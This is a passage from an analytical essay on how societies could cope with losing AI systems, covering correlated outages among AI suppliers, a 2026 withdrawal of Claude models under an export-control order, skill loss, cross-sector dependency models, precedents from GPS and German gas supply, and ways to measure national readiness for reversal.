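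OpenAI blamed its outage on a routing error, and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI said its computing centre in Memphis had failed and apologised to "compute partners" as well as to Grok's users. Anthropic could be one of those partners, since it rents all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre, for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, citing Bloomberg). But Anthropic has not linked its outage to Memphis, and nobody has confirmed a common cause.

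A firm that chose Claude as its main model and Grok as its backup might have assumed that two competitors would not share a data centre.

Users can also spread a failure from one supplier to another by switching services. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* mentions speculation that users who lost Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI's explanation does not support this, but the mechanism is plausible. In Wu's registry, companies gave no cause in 95% of their status reports. Among the developer disruptions with a stated cause, excess demand accounted for 19% and a failure at an outside cloud provider for 27%. Either could affect several AI companies at once.

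Two suppliers will sometimes fail together by chance. During the 22 months that Wu covers, about 16,000 hours, Anthropic's developer tools had 838 hours of disruption and OpenAI's had 887. If the disruptions were independent, they would have overlapped for about 46 hours (838 × 887 ÷ 16,000). If a tenth of Anthropic's 838 hours had a cause that also disrupted OpenAI, the overlap would have been about 120 hours. A small shared cause can therefore weaken a backup considerably, although these figures are rough because many disruptions raise the rate of errors without stopping a service.

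Switching to a second supplier may also take too long. The invented bank needed four hours to move its held payments to its second language model. The disruption on 3 September ended sooner than that, so the bank would have finished the move just after its first supplier recovered. Applications can switch automatically only if the software for it has been prepared in advance, as Ticong points out. Otherwise, engineers have to make the switch. Johnny Yu, an analyst quoted in ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, adds that users cannot simply transfer their logins or a half-finished conversation to another company's model.

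Two details from that morning show how a backup can seem adequate but not work when needed. Cursor, a coding tool that draws on models from several suppliers, also had problems and blamed Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Google reported no general failure of Gemini but acknowledged a fault with newly created access keys for its developer service. A firm would need one of these keys if it signed up in a hurry because its usual AI had failed.

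Ticong suggests that teams temporarily remove their main model from a workflow, before any outage, and see whether staff can finish the same task with the backup. This is a good test of substitutability, but it would not have helped a firm whose backup was also down on 3 September unless its fallback included a way of working without AI. None of the reports measured how many organisations had such a fallback or what their staff managed to do.

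### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A US government export-control directive caused a much longer loss on 12 June 2026 by barring foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. A way of bypassing the models' safeguards had prompted the order, and Anthropic restored access in stages after training a filter against it. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

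Nobody appears to have published figures on how users coped, such as how many switched to another model, how many did the work by hand and how many waited. Wu's analysis cannot supply them because it excludes disruptions longer than 24 hours.

The withdrawal was probably a mild test. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public only three days earlier, so few people could have come to depend on it for their work or lost skills by using it. Users could return to whatever they had used the week before, and Anthropic argued that other public models had comparable abilities. OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but that did not remove a model people were already using.

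An organisation outside the United States could have lost the models within hours because of an order addressed to someone else, and could not have known when they would return. Twelve full working days passed between the order, which came on a Friday, and the worldwide return. The benefits office can decide every urgent claim for only 11 working days without a language model. If it had relied on one of these models and had no substitute, it would have begun to miss urgent claims the day before the model came back.

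A government order to withdraw an older model could do far more harm than this one did, because organisations would have had years to cut staff and redesign their work around it.

### After a lasting withdrawal

The closest evidence on a lasting reversal predates ChatGPT. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied a firm that discontinued an automated accounting system and then found that its staff had lost the skills to do the work themselves. *AI Debris* relies on this study for its warning that people do not automatically regain lost skills when a system is removed.

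A customer-support assistant that suggests answers keeps the agent in the conversation, whereas an automated accounting system does the work and leaves people to handle its output. As long as the accounts are correct, managers have no reason to ask whether anyone still knows how to produce them. A four-hour outage would not have prompted the question either, since most accounting can be delayed by a few hours.

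The case covers only one firm and one kind of work, so it cannot show how common such losses are or how long recovery takes. A single firm can also hire accountants who kept their skills elsewhere, which would be much harder if every firm gave up the same software at once.

More recent withdrawals of AI have left little evidence about the people who took over the work. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon developed a machine-learning tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars, but dropped it because it was biased against women. Recruiters looked at its scores but did not rely on them alone. According to *AI Debris*, no independent account describes how they worked afterwards. Journalists and researchers have documented the bias in detail, but not whether the recruiters' own judgement had changed.

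Withdrawing a system can also create work, as the Dutch tax authority found. From 2013 to 2019 it used a self-learning system to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. After the withdrawal, officials still had to identify and compensate the victims. Government reports in 2021 indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received payment.

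An organisation that withdraws an AI for making bad decisions needs people to recheck the AI's past decisions as well as handle new cases. If the benefits office had to recheck 100 past decisions a day on top of deciding 400 urgent claims, its minimum would rise from 400 to 500 decisions a day. Its residual human capacity would fall from 1.25 to 1.00, leaving none for routine claims, even though the caseworkers were as good as before.

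*AI Debris* also warns that staff may keep using an AI's categories and rules of thumb after it is gone. Caseworkers who have read thousands of its drafts might still treat certain claimants as suspicious because the AI used to flag them. They could work at their normal speed without the AI and still repeat its mistakes. Detecting this would require checking their decisions against independently established answers, as in a skill audit.

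### What a few hours cannot show

Organisations could learn much more from outages than they do now. Together, Anthropic and OpenAI have about five disruptions a week that last an hour or more. Many would not affect a given office, but even one a month would give it three times as many tests as quarterly exercises do, and staff could not prepare for them.

The office would need to keep a short record each time:

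- when the outage began and when staff noticed it
- who waited, who switched to another AI and who worked by hand
- how much work met the quality floor
- when staff finished the work they had put off

A manager could also tell staff to start working by hand after half an hour instead of waiting for the AI to come back. Their output would then be a better guide to what they can do without it.

Even a hundred such records would cover only the first few hours of a loss, before fatigue and backlogs build up. They also would not show how well recruitment or retraining works, because no one hires or retrains caseworkers for an outage that lasts a morning. Cyberattacks can force hospitals back to paper for weeks, but they disable far more than the AI.

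A short outage can also understate how well staff can cope, because they may spend much of it finding the old forms and then work quite fast on the second day. The two errors do not reliably cancel out, so a manager cannot estimate a four-week result by adding a fixed allowance to a four-hour one.

An organization can also get through a series of short outages while losing its ability to handle a long one. In the benefits office, 13 of the 20 caseworkers can decide common claims by hand, and five of those 13 expect to retire within five years. If those five are replaced by people who have only ever checked the model's drafts, the office may handle the next four-hour outage just as it did the last, by deciding a few urgent claims and leaving the rest until the model is working again. Only a longer outage would show that fewer caseworkers could decide claims by hand.

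## Combining local results into a national measure

Drills, exercises, audits and outage records each describe one organisation. A government that wants to know whether its country could manage without AI has to combine them. Averaging the scores doesn't account for services' dependence on one another, or for the possibility that their fallback plans rely on the same people.

### Why local passes do not add up

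Suppose four services measure their residual human capacity for a four-week loss of every language model, where a score of 1 means a service can just deliver its minimum. Hospitals score 1.3, the ambulance service 1.2, payments 1.1 and the power grid 0.4. The grid cannot deliver its minimum supply, and the other three services need electricity. Once their generators run out of fuel, even well-prepared staff can do very little. The weakest essential service can therefore set the limit for all four. The average score of 1 is misleading because it treats surplus capacity in the other services as if it could make up for the grid's shortfall.

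Failures in other sectors can also disrupt an organization. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how financial instability may restrict production, a logistics failure may create shortages, and communications problems may delay the response. A hospital's own AI-off exercise would not reveal these effects, because its suppliers would still have their AI.

Combining local results can also count the same reserve several times. Suppose the hospitals, the ambulance service and a national health helpline would each need 100 extra nurses if they lost their AI. All three have an agreement with the same agency, which has 150 qualified nurses. Each service passes its own test because the agency could send it the 100 nurses it needs. If all three lost their AI together, they would need 300 nurses, but the agency could send only 150.

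The real position may be worse if 60 of the agency's nurses already work regular shifts in the hospitals, because sending them to the helpline would leave the hospitals short. The agency would then add only 90 people, or 30% of the extra staff the three services need. This overlap can't be seen in the totals from each service. A national authority would need licence numbers or some other identifier to count each nurse once and see where she already works.

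Even if services share no staff, at least one in a long list will probably fail. If ten services each have a 90% chance of coping, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that all ten cope is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the failures tend to have a common cause, all ten will cope more often than that, but when something goes wrong, several will fail at once and compete for the same help.

### Tracing a failure between services

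Economists use input-output models to trace how industries depend on each other's products. An inoperability model applies the same mathematics to failure. In a simple version:

**q = c + Aq**

Here q lists the share of normal output that each service fails to deliver, and c lists the share it loses directly when the AI is removed. The table A describes how failures spread. An entry of 0.5 means that a service loses half a percentage point of output for every point its supplier loses.

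Suppose the loss of AI directly costs the power grid 10% of its output, the telephone network 5% and the hospitals 4%. The grid needs telephones to direct repair crews, the telephone network needs power, and the hospitals need both:

- grid = 0.10 + 0.2 × telephones
- telephones = 0.05 + 0.6 × grid
- hospitals = 0.04 + 0.5 × grid + 0.3 × telephones

The first two equations depend on each other, so they have to be solved together. The grid and the telephone network each lose 12.5% of their output, and the hospitals lose 14%. An exercise in the hospitals alone would have shown a loss of 4%.

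The arithmetic is easy, but the right numbers for A are hard to find. National accounts record what industries buy from each other, but spending is a poor guide to dependence. A hospital spends little on telephone calls, yet could not summon its doctors at night without them. The model also assumes that losses spread in fixed proportions. In a power cut, a hospital with a generator might lose nothing for two days and then nearly everything, while another might find a workaround that the model does not allow for.

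### How hard the lost input is to replace

A second kind of model allows for such workarounds. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, explain it with a very simple economy that combines natural gas with everything else it uses. If everything else stays the same, their formula reduces to:

**output = [α·gʳ + (1 − α)]^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ**

Output is measured as a share of its normal level, and g is the share of the gas that remains. The weight α reflects the share of the economy's spending that goes on gas, about 1% in Germany. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily people can replace gas with other things, and is zero if they cannot do so at all.

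If a fifth of the gas disappears, g is 0.8. With σ at 0.05, r is −19 and 0.8⁻¹⁹ is about 69. The part in square brackets comes to 1.68, so output is 1.68^(−1/19), or 0.973, a loss of 2.7%. With no substitution, the loss would be 20%. The table shows the results for larger shortages.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output lost if 20% of the input goes | If 50% goes | If 90% goes |
|---|---|---|---|
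| 0 | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 36% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1% | 8% |

A little flexibility helps a lot when a fifth of an input is missing, but very little when nine tenths is missing. This difference matters for AI because gas shortages are usually partial, while a service that loses every language model loses all of that input at once.

The formula fails when the input disappears completely, because with any σ below 1 it predicts zero output. Yet the invented benefits office still decided 500 of its usual 1,000 claims a day with no language model. For a total loss, directly measuring what people can do is a better guide than an elasticity estimated from small shortages.

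### The German gas forecasts

Moll and colleagues had tested this reasoning in public. In March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, they and several co-authors forecast that if Germany suddenly lost Russian gas, which made up about 55% of its gas supply, its economic output would fall by 1% to 3% in the first year. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations estimated a loss of 6% to 12%.

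The low forecast came from a model of 40 countries and 30 sectors. In that model, a shortage could in principle spread from gas to glass to bottles to medicine. The largest loss it produced was 2.3%, which the economists rounded up to 3% to allow for effects they had left out.

Russia cut gas deliveries to Germany sharply in June 2022 and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. German output still grew by almost 2% that year. It shrank by 0.4% in the final quarter and then stagnated. Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its earlier consumption. Extra imports from other countries equalled 33% of earlier consumption, and consumption fell by 20%, which left some gas for storage.

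Production in energy-intensive industries fell by nearly 20%, but other industries declined only slightly. The chemical company BASF, for instance, made much less ammonia in Germany and more at its plants abroad. A plant manager who said his process could not run without gas may have been right, but the country could still import what the plant had made. Local results can therefore exaggerate a national loss as well as conceal one.

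The 12% forecast was clearly wrong. The low forecast is harder to judge because it compared Germany with a hypothetical Germany that had kept its gas. The Business Standard's *Who's afraid of price controls?*, an opinion article by critics of mainstream German economists, puts the short-run loss at 4%, just above the forecast range.

Germany also had five more months of Russian gas than the forecast had assumed. Moll and colleagues calculate that an immediate cut-off would still have left enough gas, with stores about 25% full at the end of the winter instead of 65%. They are judging their own forecast, but they admit mistakes. They had left out how lower consumer spending reduces production and employment, which they call probably the biggest gap in their analysis. They had also expected power stations to cut gas use by 45%, but power stations cut it by only 2%.

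### The price of losing satellite navigation

Satellite navigation is a closer precedent for AI, because many organisations depend on it without realising. Flytkjær and Sabri (2023), in *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS*, estimated that the UK would lose £1,424 million if GPS and all similar systems failed for 24 hours, and £7,644 million if they failed for seven days.

For each industry, they listed the uses of satellite signals, worked out what people would do without them and put a price on the difference. The results for individual sectors vary enormously:

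| Sector | Annual benefit (£m) | Loss in a 7-day outage (£m) | What happens in the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency services | 5,805 | 3,534 | Staff struggle to locate callers and vehicles |
| Road | 5,674 | 1,660 | Journeys take longer for everyone |
| Maritime | 568 | 1,500 | Automatic port cranes stop, with no alternative |
| Aviation | 188 | 4 | Crewed aircraft use other navigation systems |
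| Finance | 2 | 0 | Exchanges keep time with their own clocks |

The benefits for all sectors come to £13,622 million a year, or about £261 million a week. The estimated loss from a week without the signals is 29 times that, partly because the researchers could not price every benefit and partly because they used a different alternative for each figure. They measured the benefit against the best *possible* alternative, which is what Britain would have built if satellite navigation had never existed, and the loss against the best *available* alternative, which is what people could actually use when the signals failed.

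The same distinction applies to AI. A hospital that had never bought an AI system would still have its old staff and procedures, but a hospital that loses one today has only what is left of them. Flytkjær and Sabri similarly note that paper maps and sextants could in theory replace satellite navigation, but that many people no longer have the equipment or know how to use it.

They priced the disruption to emergency services partly by the cost of the extra staff needed to cover the work, but that cost can be calculated whether or not the staff exist. This weakness matters even more for AI. In the example of the three health services, the wages of 300 nurses would be easy to calculate, but the agency has only 150 to send.

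In a study for NIST, the US government's standards institute, the research organisation RTI International estimated the cost of a GPS outage. The estimate was about $1 billion a day, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *DOC Study on Economic Benefits of GPS*. Over 30 days the loss could reach $35 billion across ten industries, or $45 billion if the outage fell during planting season, according to C4ISRNET's *30 day GPS outage could cost US industry 45 billion* (2019). A national AI measure would also need to allow for seasons, since a tax office or a hospital has much less spare capacity in some months than in others.

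RTI consulted about 200 experts, according to Trajectory's *A Vulnerable GPS*. Part of the analysis, such as how mobile networks would deteriorate over the month, relies on their opinions (NIST 2020). The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, criticised the study for assuming that older radio navigation would have kept improving if GPS had never existed. That assumption lowers the estimated benefit of GPS, but it affects the estimated cost of an outage less, because people would then have to use whatever is already in place.

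### What is different about AI

The basic method of these studies is sound for a national AI measure: choose a scenario, list the uses, and find out what people would fall back on today. But several of the studies' assumptions would not hold.

The most important difference from the satellite and German gas cases is that people may need AI to organise the recovery from losing it. A government might well use AI to match reserve staff to vacancies, translate instructions or answer calls from worried citizens.

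Suppose a ministry has 6,000 retired professionals in reserve and must check each person's licence before finding them a post. Ten officials can place 1,200 people a day with AI and finish in five days, but by hand they can place only 150 a day and need 40 days. Without AI, a national plan that assumed the reserve would arrive within a week would be wrong by more than a month, even if all 6,000 people were willing and qualified.

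Replacing a lost system can also require new software. Wu found that trading programmers released less new code when AI services were disrupted. If engineers elsewhere are similar, they would build alternatives more slowly during a disruption, when their country would most need them.

Flytkjær and Sabri also treat the outage as a standalone event and assume that existing backups work as planned and that everything is restored after seven days. An AI loss might come with a cyberattack that damages the backups as well, and in a reversal the AI systems would not be restored at all. The two researchers warn that people they interviewed may have been complacent or reluctant to admit a weakness, which seems at least as likely with AI.

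Losses may also build up at different rates during an outage. The UK figures imply a loss of £1,424 million in a one-day outage but an average of about £1,092 million a day over a week. The benefits office shows the opposite pattern, because it misses no urgent claims until a backlog has built up. Multiplying the loss from one day without AI by the length of the outage could therefore greatly overstate or understate the total.

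Germany could buy gas elsewhere and had some in storage. A country that loses one AI supplier can similarly switch to another model, but in a reversal its reserve has to be people and simpler tools.

Prices would also be less informative for AI than they were for gas. When gas ran short, German spending on it rose from about 1% of national expenditure to about 4%, which gave economists a measure of how badly people needed it. If a supplier shuts down a model or a government bans it, nobody can pay more to keep using it, so spending may not reflect how badly people need it.

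### Why adoption figures do not measure dependence

By July 2026, 22% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. A figure like this counts the firms that use AI rather than those that would fail without it, which limits its value as a national measure even though it is already published regularly.

The benefit of a technology can rise while the loss from an outage falls. Since the previous UK estimate in 2017, the estimated annual benefit of satellite navigation on the roads had risen by 26%, while the estimated loss from an outage had fallen by 16%, even though the assumed outage was two days longer. More drivers were using smartphones, which can also find their position from Wi-Fi and phone masts. Across all sectors, wider use added £1,174 million to the estimated loss and better backups took away £1,171 million, so together they had almost no effect on it.

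The opposite could happen with AI. If the share of firms using it stayed at 22% for five years while those firms let their experienced staff go, dependence would rise even though adoption was flat.

A count of firms also gives a florist the same weight as a company that processes half the country's card payments, and it misses indirect dependence. The florist may truthfully answer that she uses no AI, but she cannot take a card payment if the processor's AI fraud checks have stopped. Her accounting software may also use AI without her knowing.

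A government can still use adoption figures to decide where to look first, because an industry with hardly any AI cannot have lost much capacity to it. A statistics office could make the figures more useful by also asking firms how long they could serve customers without AI and when they last tried. The answers would be rough, but it would be worth knowing if many firms had never tried.

### National efforts so far

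Governments and researchers have begun to discuss how well societies could absorb harm from AI, which is a broader subject than how well they could operate without AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines societal resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. It describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested.

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) may be the closest thing to a national measure. It proposes measuring resilience to help people manage the risks of advanced AI. A country could be resilient in this broad sense, with good cyber defences and a well-informed public, and still be unable to run its hospitals without language models. A national measure would therefore need a separate item for how much work people could still do without AI.

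Cross-sector exercises have a similar limitation. In the *AI Interrupted* discussions and the European exercises for senior officials, participants would have needed staffing lists to discover that three services were relying on the same 150 nurses.

### A workable national design

A government could start with perhaps eight functions, because testing each one requires real exercises. The UK recognises 13 sectors of critical national infrastructure, including energy, water, health, food and finance, but a sector is too broad to test. The health sector, for example, would have to be narrowed to a function such as urgent hospital care, with a stated minimum service level.

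Every organisation would use the same loss scenarios so the government could compare their results. Three scenarios would cover many of the possible losses: one major supplier unavailable for three weeks, every language model unavailable for four weeks, and all machine learning unavailable for three days. A permanent loss is too long to rehearse, so the government would have to estimate its effects from staffing and training records.

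The results should stay separate, as a profile. The table shows an invented country's results for four weeks without any language models.

| Function | Residual human capacity, tested alone | With shared staff counted once | Other functions it needs | Last live exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity switching | 0.8 | 0.8 | Telephones | 5 months ago |
| Emergency calls | 1.2 | 0.9 | Electricity, telephones | 8 months ago |
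| Urgent hospital care | 1.1 | 0.7 | Electricity, water | 14 months ago |
| Benefit payments | 1.2 | 1.2 | Electricity, bank payments | 3 months ago |
| Water treatment | Not measured | Not measured | Electricity | Never |

The four scores in the second column average about 1.08, so a single national score would be a pass. The profile instead shows a minister what needs to be done. Electricity comes first, because everything else depends on it. Emergency calls and hospitals together need more staff, and water treatment needs to be tested. A single score could also improve while hospitals got worse, if the score for benefit payments rose to 1.6.

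Inspectors would have to check a sample of the results. Suppose 400 hospitals report an average of 1.10, and inspectors retest 40 of them, chosen at random, on dates the inspectors pick. If those 40 also reported an average of 1.10 but now average only 0.88, the national figure is probably closer to 0.88. Inspectors should also test several services in one region on the same day, which is the most direct way to find out whether those services are counting on the same people.

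The profile would age quickly. Flytkjær and Sabri warn that their results may not stay valid for long because technology and reliance on it change, and AI is changing faster than satellite navigation. Each figure therefore needs a date, and old figures should eventually revert to "not measured".

### Who could collect the results and protect them

Financial and nuclear regulators already see some of this information, such as banks' dependency maps and nuclear sites' staffing records. They could probably ask for AI-off results as part of their existing supervision. Their powers vary, so a government would need to check whether each regulator could require a live exercise or only request the records of one.

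Hospitals and local services may be harder to cover, because responsibility for them is often divided. A ministry that funds them could make reporting a condition of funding. Where nobody can require them to report, a government can start with those that volunteer to do so. The UK Space Agency commissioned the satellite-navigation study from consultants, who used public information and interviews with more than 20 experts and organisations.

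One central office would still have to set the scenarios and compare the staffing lists, since no regulator covers every sector. A UK Cabinet Office working group did part of this for satellite navigation when it defined the seven-day outage. The government then published the cost estimate with a policy framework for protecting navigation and timing services, so the figures had an immediate use.

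Organisations are unlikely to fill the gaps without pressure. London Economics' *Resilient Time Dissemination* found signs that companies had too little financial incentive to buy backup timing systems, because much of the damage from a failure would fall on others. Organisations have too little incentive to keep a reserve of skilled staff for the same reason.

A complete national profile would also be valuable to an attacker, who could learn which service to hit and how long it would take to fail. The safest arrangement is for each regulator to keep the detailed results for its own sites and send the central office only totals for each function and coded staff identifiers. The codes would let the office detect staff who were counted twice without revealing their names. The office should keep an offline copy of its data that officials can read and analyse without AI, because they would need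 it most during an outage.

A government that hides every weakness is under less pressure to repair any of them. The satellite-navigation study is a useful precedent. It reported publicly that automatic cranes in British ports would stop with no alternative, but did not list the ports that would fail first. A government could do the same with AI by publishing results for each function in broad bands, such as "below the minimum", after a delay of some months. A committee of legislators could see the full figures in private and ask why a function had stayed in the lowest band for two years.

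## Judging when reversal is becoming infeasible

A national profile shows how each function would cope if it lost its AI today, but not how long it will remain possible to withdraw AI from that function permanently. To find out, the government can compare restoration time with endurance, which is how long people can live with a degraded service before the harm becomes unacceptable.

### A test for infeasibility

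Reversal is infeasible when:

**restoration time > endurance**

Suppose emergency payments could support the benefits office's claimants for six weeks. The office can withdraw its AI if the caseworkers who failed the skill audit need only a two-week refresher, but not if they are newcomers who need nine months of training.

Both quantities change over time. In an invented country, hospital laboratories use AI to interpret test results. Patients could endure 12 weeks of slow results, and the laboratories could restore their minimum service by hand in 4 weeks, so the margin is 8 weeks. But experienced staff are leaving, so restoration time grows by 2 weeks each quarter. After four quarters it reaches 12 weeks, which leaves no margin.

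A warning at that point would come too late, because repairs take time. If ministers need one quarter to agree on funding and the training needs another to take effect, the lead time is two quarters. The government should therefore act when:

**margin ≤ growth in restoration time per quarter × lead time in quarters**

Here that is 2 × 2, or 4 weeks, which the laboratories reach after two quarters. Training started then would take effect only as the margin ran out. If exercises can measure restoration time only to within 2 weeks, the government should act when the measured margin is 6 weeks, after one quarter. A country that tested its laboratories once a year would measure a margin of 8 weeks at one test and zero at the next.

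The margin can also shrink because endurance falls, for example if patients come to depend on faster results. If endurance falls by a week each quarter, the margin disappears in less than three quarters. Restoration time also doesn't always grow steadily. It could jump from weeks to years if all the people who can train others retire in the same month.

### Impossible, too costly or unwanted

When a government says it cannot withdraw an AI system, it may mean that nobody could do the work without it, that the cost would be too high, or that ministers do not want to try. Each of these obstacles needs a different remedy.

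Reversal is physically impossible if no amount of money would restore the service in time. The most relevant indicators are how many people can still teach the work and whether the manual tools and records still exist. A long failure to recover is weaker evidence because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, failure to recover by a chosen date does not show that a loss is permanent. To show that it is permanent, the government would have to explain why no realistic way to recover remains.

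When reversal is possible but very expensive, the useful figures are the extra staff each function would need, their wages and the harm people would suffer while they wait. These figures tend to rise as an organisation adapts to its AI. *AI Debris* describes how workflows and performance expectations form around a system, which makes the old methods harder to resume.

Politically unwilling ministers may repeatedly postpone a drill that already has funding, or keep a system with a known serious fault running because stopping it would be unpopular. One way to distinguish unwillingness from impossibility is to ask each service how long restoration would take with twice the budget. If the estimate falls from 30 weeks to 10, the obstacle is money or political will.

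### Early and late indicators

Restoration time is expensive to measure, so a government also needs cheaper indicators to watch between exercises. Indicators that change while there is still time to act are weaker evidence than later ones, which may appear only when it is too late.

| Indicator | Timing | Data source | Direction of warning | Main way of misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training intake | Early | Employers' and colleges' records | Fewer people start training in unaided work | Trainees may learn only to check AI output |
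| Decommissioned manual systems | Early | Equipment and software registers | More services scrap their forms, tools or non-AI software | A system may remain on the register after it has stopped working |
| Lapsed drills | Early | Drill logs | More functions pass their due date | Staff may hold every drill on time but make it too easy |
| Restoration time | Early, if measured often | Repeated exercises | It grows from one exercise to the next | Changes in the scenario can look like changes in capacity |
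| Failed exercises | Late | Inspectors' reports | More services miss their minimum | One bad week can cause a failure, and managers may avoid hard tests |
| No qualified staff | Late | Skill audits and staff records | The number who can work unaided nears zero | Certificates may outlast the skills |

A single early indicator is weak evidence. Training intake, for example, could fall because a service needs fewer people for reasons unrelated to AI. But if intake has halved, the software for manual operation is gone, and the last two drills did not happen, the government has good reason to order a live exercise ahead of schedule.

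### The enrichment paradox

The laboratory example assumes that capacity declines steadily. *The enrichment paradox* instead describes a threshold beyond which delegation feeds on itself and people lose their ability to work unaided quickly and almost irreversibly. Its model has two equations:

**dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD**

**dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD̄]**

H is human capability, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate. In the first equation, people learn at rate α from the tasks they still do themselves and forget at rate β as they delegate. Learning is slow when capability is low, because people build on what they already know. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets them start learning again even if H falls to 0.

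In the second equation, K is the AI's capability and D̄ is the average share that everyone delegates. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, at a rate set by γ, and when others delegate, at a rate set by δ. As people delegate more, H falls, which widens the gap between K and H and leads them to delegate still more.

The paper simulates 100 people over 200 steps. When K is below 0.80, average capability stays above 0.80. It ends at 0.59 when K is 0.85 and at 0.16 when K is 0.90. The paper puts the threshold at about 0.85, where capability falls most steeply.

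That figure depends partly on where people start. In the main simulation, they begin with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their tasks. In a supplementary analysis, they start at 0.95 with 2% delegated and keep nearly all their capability for any K below 1. The paper also gives a range of 0.82 to 0.92 for the threshold. However, the sensitivity tests used different baseline values from the main simulation, and three of their five ranges do not include 0.85.

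The threshold would have little use as a warning even if it were right. The paper's own conversion of benchmark scores puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023 and later models between 0.94 and 0.96. The paper treats these scores as upper bounds because benchmarks may overstate how well a model does real work.

### Do any data calibrate the model?

The forgetting rates for education, colonoscopy, navigation and aviation each come from a single result. For example, the paper converts the 21% relative fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate over 12 weeks into a forgetting rate of 0.02 a week. Any fall would produce some rate, so the calculation cannot test the model, as the paper acknowledges. The Norwegian trial, which found no clear decline, would have given a much lower rate.

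A broader test uses school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The model fits 102 scores well with only three parameters. But it takes delegation from the data instead of predicting it, so the fit does not test whether delegation leads to more delegation. Other changes in those years, including new curricula and the pandemic, could also have affected the scores.

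The threshold for near-total loss depends heavily on the assumed learning and forgetting rates. If delegation stays fixed, the first equation leads to near-total loss only when people delegate more than α ÷ (α + β) of their tasks. This threshold is about 63% with the simulation's rates (α = 0.05 for learning and β = 0.03 for forgetting) and 76% with the rates fitted to school scores. In the four single-result fits, the paper sets the learning rate to 1, which puts the threshold above 95%.

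At the rates used in the simulation, the paper's equation does not support its most alarming claim, that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. The paper does not say whether a step in the simulation is a week, a month or a year, so the table covers all three. Each case assumes that people start at 0.8, delegate everything for ten years and then delegate nothing.

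| If one step is | Capability after ten years | Time to return to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A week | Almost 0 | 2.3 years |
| A month | 0.02 | 8 years |
| A year | 0.59 | 20 years |

No choice of step length brings the recovery time near a century. One can get centuries only by combining fast forgetting from one field with slow learning from another. For example, the colonoscopy forgetting rate and the learning rate from school scores give a recovery time of about 450 years, if the learning rate is annual. The paper gives conflicting recovery times, 78 steps in the main text and about 2,000 in the supplement. The larger figure seems to come from assuming that learning never speeds up from its initial pace.

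Reversal may be infeasible even if it would take eight or twenty years rather than centuries, because most essential services could not wait nearly that long.

*Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) assumes that each hour of practice rebuilds more skill when more skill remains, because learners need mentors and working routines around them. If this effect is strong enough, skill can fall so low that it keeps falling even after the AI is gone. With the paper's illustrative values, this happens when skill drops below about 5% of its maximum. If the effect is weak, skill recovers smoothly.

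Huang and Vishnoi (2026) find in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* that people end up at either high or low skill only if they adjust how much they delegate according to whether they or the AI perform better. If delegation stays fixed, there is one stable outcome. This suggests that an employer could keep people from getting stuck at low skill by fixing the share of work they do themselves.

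None of the three models has been calibrated well enough for a government to locate its own threshold, and *The enrichment paradox* calls its threshold a "model-derived hypothesis". Battu proposes a direct test, in which teams reach the same level of AI use by different routes. If teams that once used much more AI do worse on new problems, past use matters as well as current use. Huang and Vishnoi add that researchers must choose at random which tasks people do unaided, because people who choose for themselves may avoid the hard ones, as some of METR's developers did.

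### Could slowing recovery give a warning?

*The enrichment paradox* suggests watching for critical slowing down, the tendency of many systems to recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. For example, staff who once took two weeks to return to their usual unaided speed after a software change might now take ten.

Researchers often look for this in autocorrelation, which measures how closely each reading resembles the one before. If a disturbance fades at rate λ and the readings are a time t apart, the autocorrelation is:

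**autocorrelation = e^(−λt)**

Suppose λ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 a week. With weekly readings, autocorrelation rises from 0.61 to 0.90, which is a clear change. With quarterly readings, 13 weeks apart, it rises only from almost 0 to 0.27. Three years of quarterly exercises give 12 readings and a margin of error of more than 0.5, so nobody could detect the change. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review, warns that detection depends on the length of the record and on how frequent and accurate the readings are.

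The most encouraging evidence about people comes from education, where *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) reports slowing in 88.2% of students before they dropped out. It cautions that human systems are less predictable than physical ones, partly because people can choose to change course. Digital learning systems also record students' activity far more often than any service could run an exercise.

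Results elsewhere are less encouraging. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) reached the conclusion in their title, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports a similar failure for honey bee colonies. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) explains that when conditions change at a realistic speed, slowing may become detectable only long after the point of no return. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that in systems with several interacting parts, the signal may appear only very close to the tipping point.

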